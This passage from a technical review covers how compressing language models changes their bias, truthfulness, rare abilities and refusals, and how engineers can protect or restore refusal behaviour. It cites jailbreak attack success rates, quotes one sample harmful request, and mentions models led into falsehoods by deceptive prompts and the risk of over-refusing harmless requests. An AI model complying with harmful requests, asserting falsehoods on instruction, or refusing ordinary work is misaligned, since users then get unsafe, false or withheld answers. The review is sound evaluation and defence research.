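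The article test gives a different result. The rates hardly changed down to about 4 bits, but at 1.1 bits the share of stereotyped continuations almost quadrupled, while refusals held steady. Answers that both judges classed as challenging the stereotype fell by 30.5 percentage points. Compression may not explain all of this, because the 1.1-bit model is a separate build designed for low precision throughout. In Gemma-4-31B, stereotyped continuations rose from 28.2% to 45.1% at 2.2 bits according to one judge, but only from 43.5% to 48.6% according to the other.

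Repetitive and cut-off text complicates these comparisons. At 2.8 bits, 26% of Qwen's continuations only repeated the biased opening, and the judge at first labelled some of them as endorsements. Ferrara therefore excluded them from the rates in the table. The length limit cut off 23% of the continuations from the 2.2-bit Gemma model. Excluding these lowers the model's rate of endorsing stereotypes from 45.1% to 38.6%.

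Ferrara suggests that refusals survive because training reinforces them directly, which leaves a wide margin for error, whereas models get little direct training in not volunteering stereotypes. This is plausible, but he did not measure those margins. At about 5 bits, reasoning before answering lowered the stereotype rate in the eight-language test from 30.5% to 17.2% in Qwen, but only from 32.3% to 31.0% in Gemma. A bias test should therefore use the reasoning setting that users will have.

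### Truthfulness under misleading prompts

After compression, a model can also keep its knowledge but become easier to mislead. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) tested quantized models on logic, common sense and popular misconceptions, using 15 variants of honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The models' answers stayed stable under honest and neutral instructions, but deceptive instructions could make them state falsehoods. The researchers examined the activations layer by layer and found that the models still represented the truth internally.

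A factual quiz with neutral wording would not reveal whether a compressed model gives in to deceptive instructions. Inspecting the activations would not reveal it either, because the fault appears only in what the model writes. Uncompressed models can also give in to such instructions, so testers have to run the same prompts on the original model before they can attribute the fault to compression.

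### Which tests to run

As in a refusal test, both models should get the same prompts, and most tests should use full written answers.

| Behaviour | Test | What cannot replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting personal details | Put invented details in a conversation and ask for them, with and without examples of declining | Refusal rates or tests of memorised text |
| Not reciting private text | Give the opening of a private passage from the training data and check the continuation | Tests with details from the conversation |
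| Recognising missing information | Use both ambiguous and informative BBQ items, with several wordings | A total bias score |
| Not volunteering stereotypes | Ask for advice and for continuations of biased articles | Multiple-choice bias tests |
| Truthfulness | Ask the same questions with honest, neutral and deceptive instructions | A neutral quiz |
| Ethical judgement | Ask for verdicts with and without examples, and count unusable answers separately | Accuracy without examples |
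| Fair decisions | Change only the person's group, and report accuracy with the gap | The gap alone |

The tests should also run in the languages that users speak. *Lost in Translation* (2026) examined one item, about an elderly woman setting up a smartphone, in eight languages. Every model strongly preferred the stereotyped ending in English, but the preference reversed in some other languages. Sensitivity to compression also varies by language and by test. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* found English more sensitive than French on one bias test and less sensitive than other languages on another.

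Translated prompts need checking by a fluent speaker, and it helps to include some prompts originally written in the target language. *MBBQ* (2024) used hand-checked translations of BBQ into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and found that models' ability to answer the questions varied by language. It recommends measuring that ability separately from bias, because a model that misunderstands a question can look biased or neutral by accident.

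Small samples are a particular problem when a tester splits results by language. In *QuantiBias*, stereotypes in French rose by 14 points in the 1.1-bit model, while the average over eight languages rose by 1.8. But each language had only about 200 answers per model, and about five of the 96 such comparisons would appear significant by chance. The full set of 320 prompts, with five answers to each, measured the average change to within about 3 points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many prompts.

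## Testing ordinary and rare capabilities

Clustering appears to preserve most ordinary skills at about 5 bits per weight. At 2 bits, the losses are uneven, and knowledge tends to decline more than common sense. Evidence on rare abilities comes almost entirely from studies of uniform quantization, so anyone who depends on such an ability in a clustered model would need to test it directly.

### What clustered models keep

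*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* gives task scores for models whose individual weights had been clustered. ARC contains school science questions in an easy and a hard set. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. In WinoGrande, it picks which of two nouns fits a sentence, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. The "scrambled" columns give scores for the same models after the researchers gave one feed-forward matrix random shared values in random order.

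| Test | Llama 3.1-8B, clustered | Llama, scrambled | Qwen2.5-7B, clustered | Qwen, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 80.4% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.0% | 48.2% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| HellaSwag | 70.4% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 62.0% |
| WinoGrande | 73.6% | 71.8% | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| BoolQ | 81.4% | 77.6% | 84.6% | 80.6% |
| MMLU | 68.2% | 61.0% | 73.9% | 63.7% |

The researchers report that clustering largely preserved the Llama model's accuracy. They compare it with the uncompressed model only in a chart, so the table does not show how many points the model lost on each task. The table does show that scrambling one matrix lowered scores on MMLU more than on any other test. Llama's MMLU score fell by 7 points and Qwen's by 10, although Llama's perplexity rose by only 7%. The tests used 500-example subsets, so differences of a point or two mean little.

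Liao and colleagues, who clustered short lists of weights, found a similar contrast at 2 bits. Llama-2-7B's average on common-sense tasks fell from 64.8% to 56.6%. On MMLU, a 2-bit version also trained on instructions scored 30.7%, compared with 45.9% for the original model and 25% for guessing. The same procedure at 2.88 bits scored 45.1%, so most of the knowledge that MMLU measures was lost between 2.88 and 2 bits.

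They also clustered the language part of LLaVA-Next-8B, a model that reads images. Its score for answering questions about scanned documents was 78.2% before compression, 77.6% at 4.13 bits, 74.8% at 2.87 and 56.7% at 2.14. GPTQ and AWQ scored zero at about 2 bits, so clustering worked better, but the 2.14-bit model had still lost more than a quarter of its original score.

### Retraining the centroids and labels

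In the single-weight study, training the centroids while leaving every weight's label unchanged recovered 30 to 40% of the accuracy lost to clustering. The study gives no scores for separate tasks after this retraining, so the average could have improved without any gain in rare abilities.

Liao and colleagues recovered less of the loss at 2 bits. After a first round of adjustment on a small sample, they trained the centroids on 16 million tokens of general text. This raised the average score for Llama-3-8B from 53.6% to 57.8%, recovering 28% of the remaining gap to the uncompressed model's 68.6%. For Llama-2-7B, it recovered 15%.

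Fixed labels limit what such training can do, because weights that share a centroid must still move together. Prutianova, Bogdanova and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable Vector Quantization for Large Language Models*, therefore trained the labels of codebook models as well. A label is a whole number, so it cannot change by a small amount as ordinary training requires. Their method keeps a full-precision copy of the weights during training and repeats these steps:

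1. Match each piece of the copy to its nearest codebook entry.
2. Run a block of layers with those entries and measure how far its output is from the original block's.
3. Work out how the entries should change to reduce that error, and apply the same change to the copy.

After many small changes, a piece of the copy may be closer to a different codebook entry, and its label switches to that entry. The finished model contains only the labels and the codebook. For models with AQLM's type of codebook, this method cut the average accuracy loss from 3.7 to 2.2 points.

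The most striking results are for Llama 3 70B. QTIP is a codebook method in which neighbouring labels depend on one another. Accuracy is the average score on WinoGrande, both ARC sets and PIQA (a test of physical common sense).

| Version | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 2.59 | 77.6% |
| QuIP# | 2.00 | 5.77 | 43.5% |
| QuIP#, retrained | 2.00 | 5.33 | 73.7% |
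| QTIP | 2.00 | 4.97 | 48.2% |
| QTIP, retrained | 2.00 | 4.48 | 75.0% |
| AQLM-type codebook, trained labels | 2.07 | 4.74 | 70.4% |

Retraining the QuIP# model lowered its perplexity by less than half a point but raised its accuracy by 30 points. Perplexity was a poor indicator of the model's low accuracy before retraining. The uncompressed Llama 3 8B had a similar perplexity, 5.54, and an accuracy of 70.8%.

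The failure was also uneven across tasks. The QuIP# model scored 68.9% on WinoGrande but close to guessing on PIQA (54.7%) and ARC-Easy (32.2%). On the other models, retraining improved QuIP# by only 0.9 points on average, so such a collapse is not typical of the method. Prutianova and colleagues appear to have taken the QuIP# and QTIP scores from earlier papers, and a faulty file or scoring setup could also explain the low scores. Whatever the cause, an engineer who checked only perplexity would have missed the poor results on ARC-Easy's simple science questions.

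### Equal scores, different answers

Even an unchanged accuracy score can hide many changed answers. Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, 50 of its correct answers become wrong and 50 of its wrong answers become correct:

| | Compressed model correct | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 650 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 250 |

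Both models score 70%, but 100 answers, or 10%, have switched between correct and wrong. If the 50 newly wrong answers all concern medicine and the 50 newly correct ones concern film trivia, the compressed model is worse for a clinic despite the equal score. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses this kind of table to prove that equal accuracy does not guarantee the same answers. Two models that each score 70% on 1,000 questions could share as few as 400 correct answers.

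Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues named these switches "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They tested six forms of quantization on seven tasks and found that accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They did not count answers that changed from one wrong option to another.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because a model's confidence is usually lower on its wrong answers, so they change more easily. 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.3% of Llama-2-7B's correct answers on MMLU and 15.3% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if the model had started with 500 of each, about 47 correct answers would become wrong and 77 wrong ones would change. If a third of those 77 became correct, the model would gain 26 correct answers. Accuracy would fall by only about 2 points, although 73 answers would have switched between correct and wrong.

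More recent work measures the same effect for each token. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals, though none used clustering. The study counted how often the most probable next token changed and compared this with the total variation between the two models' predictions:

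TV = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to token v. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.1. Averaged over a text, the total variation was close to the share of top tokens that changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. A reported value of 0.08 therefore suggests that about 8% of the top tokens changed. The ratio was lower on computer code for two models.

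An engineer who has both the original and the compressed model can directly count the tokens that change between them, using a separate text for each ability that matters. If 3% change on English news and 12% on Amharic health leaflets, the model's handling of Amharic health text needs closer testing. Not every change is an error, and, as in a refusal test, the engineer should also discount the changes between two runs of the original model, an approach that *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes.

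### Rare words and seldom-mentioned facts

The idea that compression harms rare cases most comes from image recognition. In 2019 and 2020, Hooker and colleagues found that pruned and quantized image classifiers kept their overall accuracy but changed their answers on a small set of underrepresented images. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites that work and reports a similar pattern for rare words in small language models.

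They tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights on 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous". Each model had to use the word in sentences and, separately, define it. All the compressed files were in GGUF formats, so the results concern uniform quantization. At about 2.6 bits per weight, the models fell into three groups:

- Three models, with 3.1 to 3.8 billion weights, stopped working almost entirely.
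- Models with less than two billion weights lost 20 to 67% of their correct definitions, usually far more than they lost in using the words.
- Most models with three billion weights or more lost less than 15%.

Such a loss can be hard to notice. After compression, Granite-4.0-H-1B used the rare words it was given almost as often as before, but its share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. The compressed model wrote a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe, whereas the full-precision model had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song.

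A comparison with 100 common words suggests that rarity itself makes a word's definition more likely to be lost in compression. All eight models below two billion weights lost a larger share of their correct definitions for rare words than for common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost 47% of its correct definitions for rare words and 3% for common words.

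Harmless and harmful compression raised perplexity by similar amounts, so perplexity could not be used to tell them apart. It rose by 44.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 3.6% of its definitions, and by 47.6% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, which lost 43.6%. The standard 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly damage definitions in models with at least one billion weights.

Compression affects facts differently from words. Wu and colleagues found that strong compression often reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues saw the same tendency in short biographies written by quantized models (*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, 2025). The largest drop, 3.7 points, was for the people mentioned most often on Wikipedia.

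These findings can be reconciled. Singh and colleagues found the clearest losses in very small models, while Wu and colleagues used models with eight or nine billion weights. The original models also knew most of the rare words but few of the obscure facts, so they had little knowledge of those facts to lose.

Flips from wrong to right may also make obscure facts look more durable than they are. Suppose a model knows 500 of 1,000 famous facts and 150 of 1,000 obscure ones. After compression, it forgets 20% of the facts it knew in each group and gets 20 new answers right by luck in each. Its score falls by 16% on famous facts, from 500 to 420, but by only 7% on obscure ones, from 150 to 140, even though it forgot the same share of both. A test of rare facts should therefore report forgotten and newly correct answers separately.

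Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on clustering because they tested AQLM. Compressing Llama 3.1-8B with 2-bit AQLM reduced its accuracy from 26.0% to 12.3% on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. In the single-weight clustering study, 2-bit AQLM raised the same model's perplexity by only a third. A codebook model can therefore still write acceptable text after losing about half of its accuracy on such questions.

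The models often remained confident in the answers they now got wrong, so a hesitant tone is not a reliable warning of errors. However, *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that quantization occasionally improved recall, much as LASER improved some models by removing small components of their weights.

### Less common languages

Mekala and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, in 26 languages. They hid a fact in a long text and asked the model to find it. Scores hardly changed in any group of languages at 8 bits, but English scores fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points at 4 bits, depending on the format.

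Scores in less common languages (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil) fell by 4.7 points with AWQ and 8.4 with NF4. Scores in other widely used languages fell more with NF4, by 14 points. The amount of text available in a language therefore doesn't reliably predict how much compression will lower its scores, so a test in Swahili cannot replace one in Polish.

Of these formats, NF4 is the closest to clustering single weights, and its effects varied widely between models. On the multilingual test, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. An engineer therefore cannot assume that compression will not harm a large model, or that a format that worked for one model will work for another.

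The type of test also affects the result. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which compression lowered Japanese scores by an average of 1.7% on automatic benchmarks, but by 16.0% when people judged answers to realistic prompts. For a language that matters to safety, fluent speakers should therefore read full answers from both the original and the compressed model.

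### Long texts

Losses also tend to grow with the length of the text. When Mekala and colleagues hid information in English texts of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the scores of 4-bit models fell most at 128,000 tokens, by up to 23 points on average. The researchers suggest that rounding errors build up in the signals that encode each token's position.

A simple calculation shows another way in which length could magnify an error. The attention part of a layer scores every earlier token and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the relevant token scores g higher than each of n irrelevant ones, its share is:

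share = eᵍ ÷ (eᵍ + n)

With g = 12, the relevant token gets 95% of the attention among 8,000 other tokens and 56% among 128,000. If compression lowers g to 10, its share falls to 73% in the shorter text but to only 15% in the longer one.

SWSC compresses the query and key matrices, which produce the attention scores, so a model compressed this way especially needs testing on long texts. Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles is not a substitute, because a model can often predict a word from the text just before it.

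Some long-text tests are too hard to reveal damage. Mekala and colleagues also asked models to judge pairs of true and false claims about whole novels. The uncompressed models got both claims right about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The small drop after compression is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can still follow a book.

### Long chains of reasoning

Small errors can also accumulate over many steps of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 20 steps correctly 82% of the time. If compression lowers the accuracy of each step to 98%, that figure falls to 67%. For 100 steps, the figures are 37% and 13%. Models sometimes correct their mistakes, so real losses may be smaller.

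Dutta and colleagues tested 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one quantization method and found flip rates of 12 to 30% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2 to 4% on trivia questions, which need little reasoning. Model size also matters. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which moving from about 5 to 3 bits left a 14-billion-weight model at 89% on GSM8K, while a 1.5-billion-weight model fell from 59.1% to 46.5%.

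A question such as "What is the capital of the country where this author was born?" requires the model to identify the country before it can name the capital. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, quantization damaged the first step most. A tester should therefore also ask about each step separately, to learn whether the model has lost a fact or the ability to combine facts.

The clearest result for clustered weights is still Apple's, in which a model compressed to 3.7 bits kept 91% of its original GSM8K score before any repair. GSM8K problems are short, though, and the result does not extend to reasoning that runs for thousands of tokens.

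### When a rare ability matters for safety

Suppose a user writes in Amharic that their mother's face is drooping on one side and she cannot lift her arm. The model has to understand the language, recognise a possible stroke and tell the user to call an ambulance. If compression damages any of these abilities, the model may recommend rest instead. A refusal test would not detect this failure, because the model is right to answer the request.

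Such messages may be a small share of all prompts and still be numerous. If one prompt in 100,000 describes an emergency in a less common language, a service with ten million prompts a day receives 100 of them. An ability belongs in the safety tests when its loss could cause serious harm and users could not easily notice the mistake. By this standard, the tests should cover reading an allergy warning deep in a medical file, but they usually don't need to cover knowledge of a minor poet.

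### Building a test set for rare abilities

Testing starts with a list of abilities, based on what the model's users do and what could go wrong. People who know the field or language should then write the test cases. Each rare case needs an ordinary counterpart that differs from it as little as possible, like the common words in the study by Singh and colleagues.

| Ability | Rare case | Ordinary counterpart |
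|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | Stroke symptoms described in Amharic | The same message in English |
| Knowing a rare word | "What does 'emetic' mean on this bottle?" | "What does 'painkiller' mean on this bottle?" |
| Recalling a rare fact | First aid for a stonefish sting | First aid for a bee sting |
| Reading a long text | An allergy note deep in a 100,000-token medical file | The same note in a one-page file |
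| Reasoning in many steps | A dose that takes ten steps to calculate | A dose that takes two steps |

If the compressed model fails both versions, the damage is probably general. If it fails only the rare version, the likely cause is the rare language, word, fact or length.

The engineer should test the uncompressed model first, because cases it fails cannot show a loss from compression, although they may show that the model was never suitable for the task. But keeping only the cases it passed in one run, and using that run as the baseline, can make compression appear to cause a loss when it hasn't. Suppose the original has a 70% chance of passing each of 200 cases. It passes about 140 on the first run and about 98 of those 140 on a second, so an identical copy would seem to have lost 42. The engineer should therefore use one run to choose the cases, then test both models on those cases in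 new runs.

Automatic scoring also needs checking on both the original and the compressed model. Singh and colleagues scored definitions by checking for accepted synonyms. For models below two billion weights, a separate AI judge found that 64% of the definitions rejected at full precision were correct, compared with 26% at the lowest precision. Because scoring errors can differ between the two versions, a person should read a sample of accepted and rejected answers from each.

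The calibration data and any text used for retraining should also exclude the test cases. Otherwise the compressed model may do well on those cases without having kept the wider ability.

The final comparison should pair the answers case by case, as in a refusal test. Granite-4.0-H-1B's definitions changed from correct to wrong for 179 words and from wrong to correct for 21. Random changes would rarely produce such an imbalance, so this is strong evidence of a real loss. When the imbalance is smaller, the engineer also needs a statistical margin for acceptable loss, fixed in advance.

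Evaluators should then label each lost case by what the compressed model did instead. If the model no longer understands a message in Amharic and says it cannot help, the user can look elsewhere. Confident advice to let a stroke patient sleep is far more dangerous, but each answer counts as one failure in an accuracy score.

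## Protecting or restoring safety behaviour

Engineers can protect a model's refusals before, during or after compression. The most cautious step is to leave the most sensitive matrices uncompressed, because this requires no further training. Training can restore more of the refusal behaviour, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests or lose rare abilities. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on uniform quantization, so the claims below about using them on clustered channels are inferences.

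### What a repair can change in a clustered model

Clustering normally fixes each channel's label. A repair can then change three things:

- **Centroids.** Moving one can restore a shift that all the channels in its cluster shared, but not a difference between them.
- **The low-rank correction.** Adjusting it can restore such differences, but only along a limited number of directions.
- **Exempted channels.** These keep their original weights. An exempted channel is a cluster with one member, so it costs as much as one more cluster. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, exempting 64 channels adds 0.25 bits per weight.

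### Before compression

The calibration data for an activation-weighted correction should include harmful requests followed by refusals, and similar but harmless requests followed by helpful answers. For example, it could pair "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" with "Which foods are poisonous to dogs?". Without the second kind, the procedure does not measure errors that would make the model refuse harmless questions.

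The answers should come from the original model, since the aim is to preserve its behaviour. The text should use the same chat template and system prompt as the deployed model. Collecting the activations takes little computing time. An engineer using SWSC would need to replace its plain correction with a weighted one.

The main objection is that a few such examples may change nothing. In the earlier four-channel calculation, harmful requests had to make up more than half of the sample to preserve a moderately active direction. Giving them more weight solves that problem, but because the correction has a fixed rank, it can leave less room for directions that other inputs need.

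Suppose a correction has rank 2 and the weighted error has three parts, with these singular values: 10 for ordinary grammar, 3 for Amharic and 2 for refusals. The correction restores grammar and Amharic. If the engineer gives harmful requests four times the weight, the singular value for refusals doubles to 4, and the correction restores grammar and refusals instead. The refusal test improves and perplexity barely changes, but the model has lost its ability to use Amharic.

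A safer design keeps the existing correction and adds a few ranks fitted to the remaining error on safety prompts. Sixteen extra ranks add 0.125 bits per weight. These ranks can still affect other inputs that activate the same directions, so the engineer has to repeat the tests of rare abilities.

Leaving some matrices uncompressed avoids this competition. An engineer can check each layer for lost refusals and skip compression in the layers where the most refusals are lost, much as Xu and colleagues did for compressed caches.

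Exempting matrices from compression takes more storage. Llama-2-7B has 64 query and key matrices, and leaving four of them at 16 bits raises their average from 2 to about 2.9 bits per weight. This remedy works poorly when damage builds up over many layers, because the engineer would have to exempt most of the model.

### Keeping critical weights at full precision

Exempting individual weights is more selective. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, by Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, gives each weight a safety score:

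safety score = I(safety) − β · I(general)

I is the average squared gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the weight affects the model's prediction error on some text. The safety text came from AdvBench and the general text from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Subtracting the second term lowers the score of weights that also matter for general text. The researchers set β to 1 and used 128 examples from each dataset.

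They calculated a fairness score in the same way, using pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and added the two scores. They then kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and compressed the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

The language comparison tested three models on 315 harmful prompts in each of English, Korean and Arabic. Ordinary quantization often reduced safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen-2.5-7B's share of safe answers fell by 0.1 percentage points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. The table shows the share of safe answers under AWQ, with and without protection.

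| Model | Language | Uncompressed | AWQ | AWQ, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
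| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

Protection keeps weights at their original values, but that cannot explain Llama's results in Korean and Arabic. With all its original weights, the model gave safe answers to only 15.2% of the Korean prompts, compared with 66.1% under protection.

The judge counted every refusal as safe, so the model may have become more cautious in general. It scored 74.4% on AlpacaEval, up from 66.8% before compression, so it had not stopped answering ordinary English requests. But none of the benchmarks measured over-refusal, in Korean or any other language.

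Chen and colleagues got a more believable result from a similar form of protection. They kept the safety-critical weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat at 16 bits and compressed the others to 4 bits. This protection brought attack success back to 25.0% at the sampling setting where AWQ had raised it from 25.1% to 42.4%.

The main objection is that the model stays large. Keeping 60% of its weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the record of which weights are exempt. In the study by Al Hakim and colleagues, two 8-bit formats lowered the share of safe answers by at most 3.6 points in any language, so a smaller 8-bit model would have kept most of the original safety without exempting any weights.

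Protecting 20% of the weights brings the average down to 6.4 bits per weight. In Llama, this lowered attack success on 300 harmful prompts from 9.7% in the original model to 6.7%, but accuracy on SafetyBench fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

The researchers report that their score outperforms the one Chen and colleagues used, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. In the safety tests, their score gave lower attack success on the 300 prompts, but Chen and colleagues' score did better on a set of 939, whichever share of weights they protected.

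For channel clustering, an engineer could add up the scores within each channel and exempt the highest-scoring channels from clustering. The safety examples should cover the languages that users speak.

### Steering compression with two reference models

Another approach changes what the compression procedure tries to achieve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, used both the finished chat model and the pre-trained model it came from. They adjusted the compression to keep the result close to the chat model and away from the pre-trained one:

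loss = KL(F ‖ Q) − α · KL(P ‖ Q)

F, P and Q are the probabilities that the chat model, the pre-trained model and the compressed model give to the next token. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(F ‖ Q) = Σ F(v) · log( F(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over tokens v, and the result is zero when the two sets are equal. The first term of the loss therefore rewards imitating the chat model, but only on the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probability. The second term rewards differing from the pre-trained model. It covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two reference models, because later training changed the predictions there. In both terms, the probabilities are first rescaled to sum to 1 over the 500 tokens. The constant α sets the strength of the second term, and the researchers chose 0.75.

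They applied the loss to OSTQuant, a method that rotates and rescales weights and activations before rounding both to 4 bits. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench and the average on 11 tests of ordinary capability.

| Model | SafetyBench: original | OSTQuant | With new loss | Ordinary tests: original | OSTQuant | With new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
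| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 62.3% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 68.7% | 67.0% | 66.4% |

The method needs little compute or calibration data. It took 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B on one data-centre processor, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant, and it was calibrated on 128 samples of Wikipedia text. It also needs the pre-trained model, which some developers do not release.

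The evidence on refusals is thin because SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Wee and colleagues also report that, on Qwen2 7B, their method had the lowest AdvBench attack success rate of those they compared, which is encouraging but covers only one model. Wikipedia text contains no harmful requests, so the second term responds to every difference that chat training made, including changes in style.

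The loss also rewards exaggerating the effects of chat training, which could increase over-refusal. Wee and colleagues state that a version covering every token, with α equal to 1, is lowest when the compressed model matches the chat model exactly, but a two-token example shows otherwise, even at their chosen α of 0.75. Suppose the chat model begins its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot help") 90% of the time and with "Here" 10% of the time, while the pre-trained model begins with each 50% of the time. A perfect copy of the chat model has a loss of −0.38, while a model that begins with "I" 99% of the time has a lower loss of −1.07.

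In the experiments, perplexity rose to about 69,000 when α was 1 and the sums covered every token. Selecting 500 tokens kept it near 8.4. OSTQuant's transformations may also have limited the exaggeration, because they change the model's output only through rounding.

In a clustered model, an engineer could use this loss to adjust the centroids and the correction. These can change the output more freely, so the exaggeration could be worse. Using a smaller α and testing the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would be sensible precautions.

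### Repairing earlier damage during compression

Compression can also repair damage that happened before it. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, worked on chat models that had lost refusals when a developer trained them for a new task. Their procedure has three steps:

1. In the original chat model, fit a simple classifier at each layer that separates activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones.
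2. While compressing the retrained model, adjust the scaling and clipping of its numbers so that activations on harmless inputs stay close to their previous values.
3. At the same time, push activations on harmful inputs towards the harmful side of the classifier.

For a harmful input, the third step minimises log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the classifier's score. This loss is large when the classifier classifies the input as harmless and close to zero when it confidently classifies it as harmful. The method requires harmful requests but no written refusals.

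The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions, 10% of which were harmful. Its harmful score on AdvBench requests rose to 44.2%, and the repair lowered it to 8.7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. For Gemma2-9B, the harmful score fell from 67.1% to 4.0% and accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5%. Repairing a seven-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

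All of these models used 8 bits, so the results do not show whether the method works under compression that badly damages the model. The main comparison has no retrained model with ordinary 8-bit compression, which would show how much the extra steps contributed. It also doesn't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a classifier that reacts to alarming words could push the model towards refusing those as well.

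The low-rank correction of a clustered model could serve the same purpose. One of its components could activate on harmful requests and strengthen the signal that later layers use to refuse them.

### Patching the compressed model

Q-resafe, the method of Chen and colleagues, acts after compression:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and compressed models.
2. Label the original's answer as preferred and the compressed model's answer as rejected.
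3. Find the weights that matter most for safety by multiplying each weight by its gradient.
4. Train the compressed model to favour the preferred answers, changing only those weights.
5. Repeat the third step from time to time, because the important weights change during training.

The training method is called direct preference optimization. For each pair of answers it minimises:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( q(a)/q₀(a) ) − log( q(b)/q₀(b) ) ] )

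Here a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. q is the probability from the model in training, and q₀ is the probability from the compressed model before the patch. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when training makes the original model's answer more likely relative to the compressed model's answer.

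Chen and colleagues tested updating different shares of the weights in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. The prompts came from ordinary conversations. The uncompressed model scored 6.65 on MT-Bench, which rates general answers from 1 to 10.

| Weights updated | Attack success | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
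| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Chen and colleagues limited how many weights they updated, partly to protect the model's usefulness, but its MT-Bench score rose as they updated more. The limit mainly saved time. In another comparison, preference training without the limit reached the same attack success rate, 2.4%, but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2.

The patch was less effective at lower precision, with attack success of 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. The 2-bit rate is still far below the 40.1% for unpatched AQLM at the same precision. When the sample text contained ten harmful examples, the patched 4-bit model answered 13.5% of harmful requests, so the patch did not fully cancel the effect of bad data.

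One weakness is that the procedure rejects the compressed model's answer even when it is a good refusal. Engineers can remove such pairs and also check the original model's answers, which sometimes comply with harmful requests.

The patch would have less capacity in a clustered model. Chen and colleagues trained two thin matrices and folded their product into the compressed weights. Their main text gives a rank of 2,048, at which the two matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix hold as many numbers as the full matrix, but an appendix gives 128. If the labels stay fixed, the engineer cannot fold such changes into a channel-clustered matrix and has to store them in the correction, where rank 128 already takes 1 bit per weight. Training the centroids as well would add some capacity without increasing the file size.

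### Projecting an adapter onto safe directions

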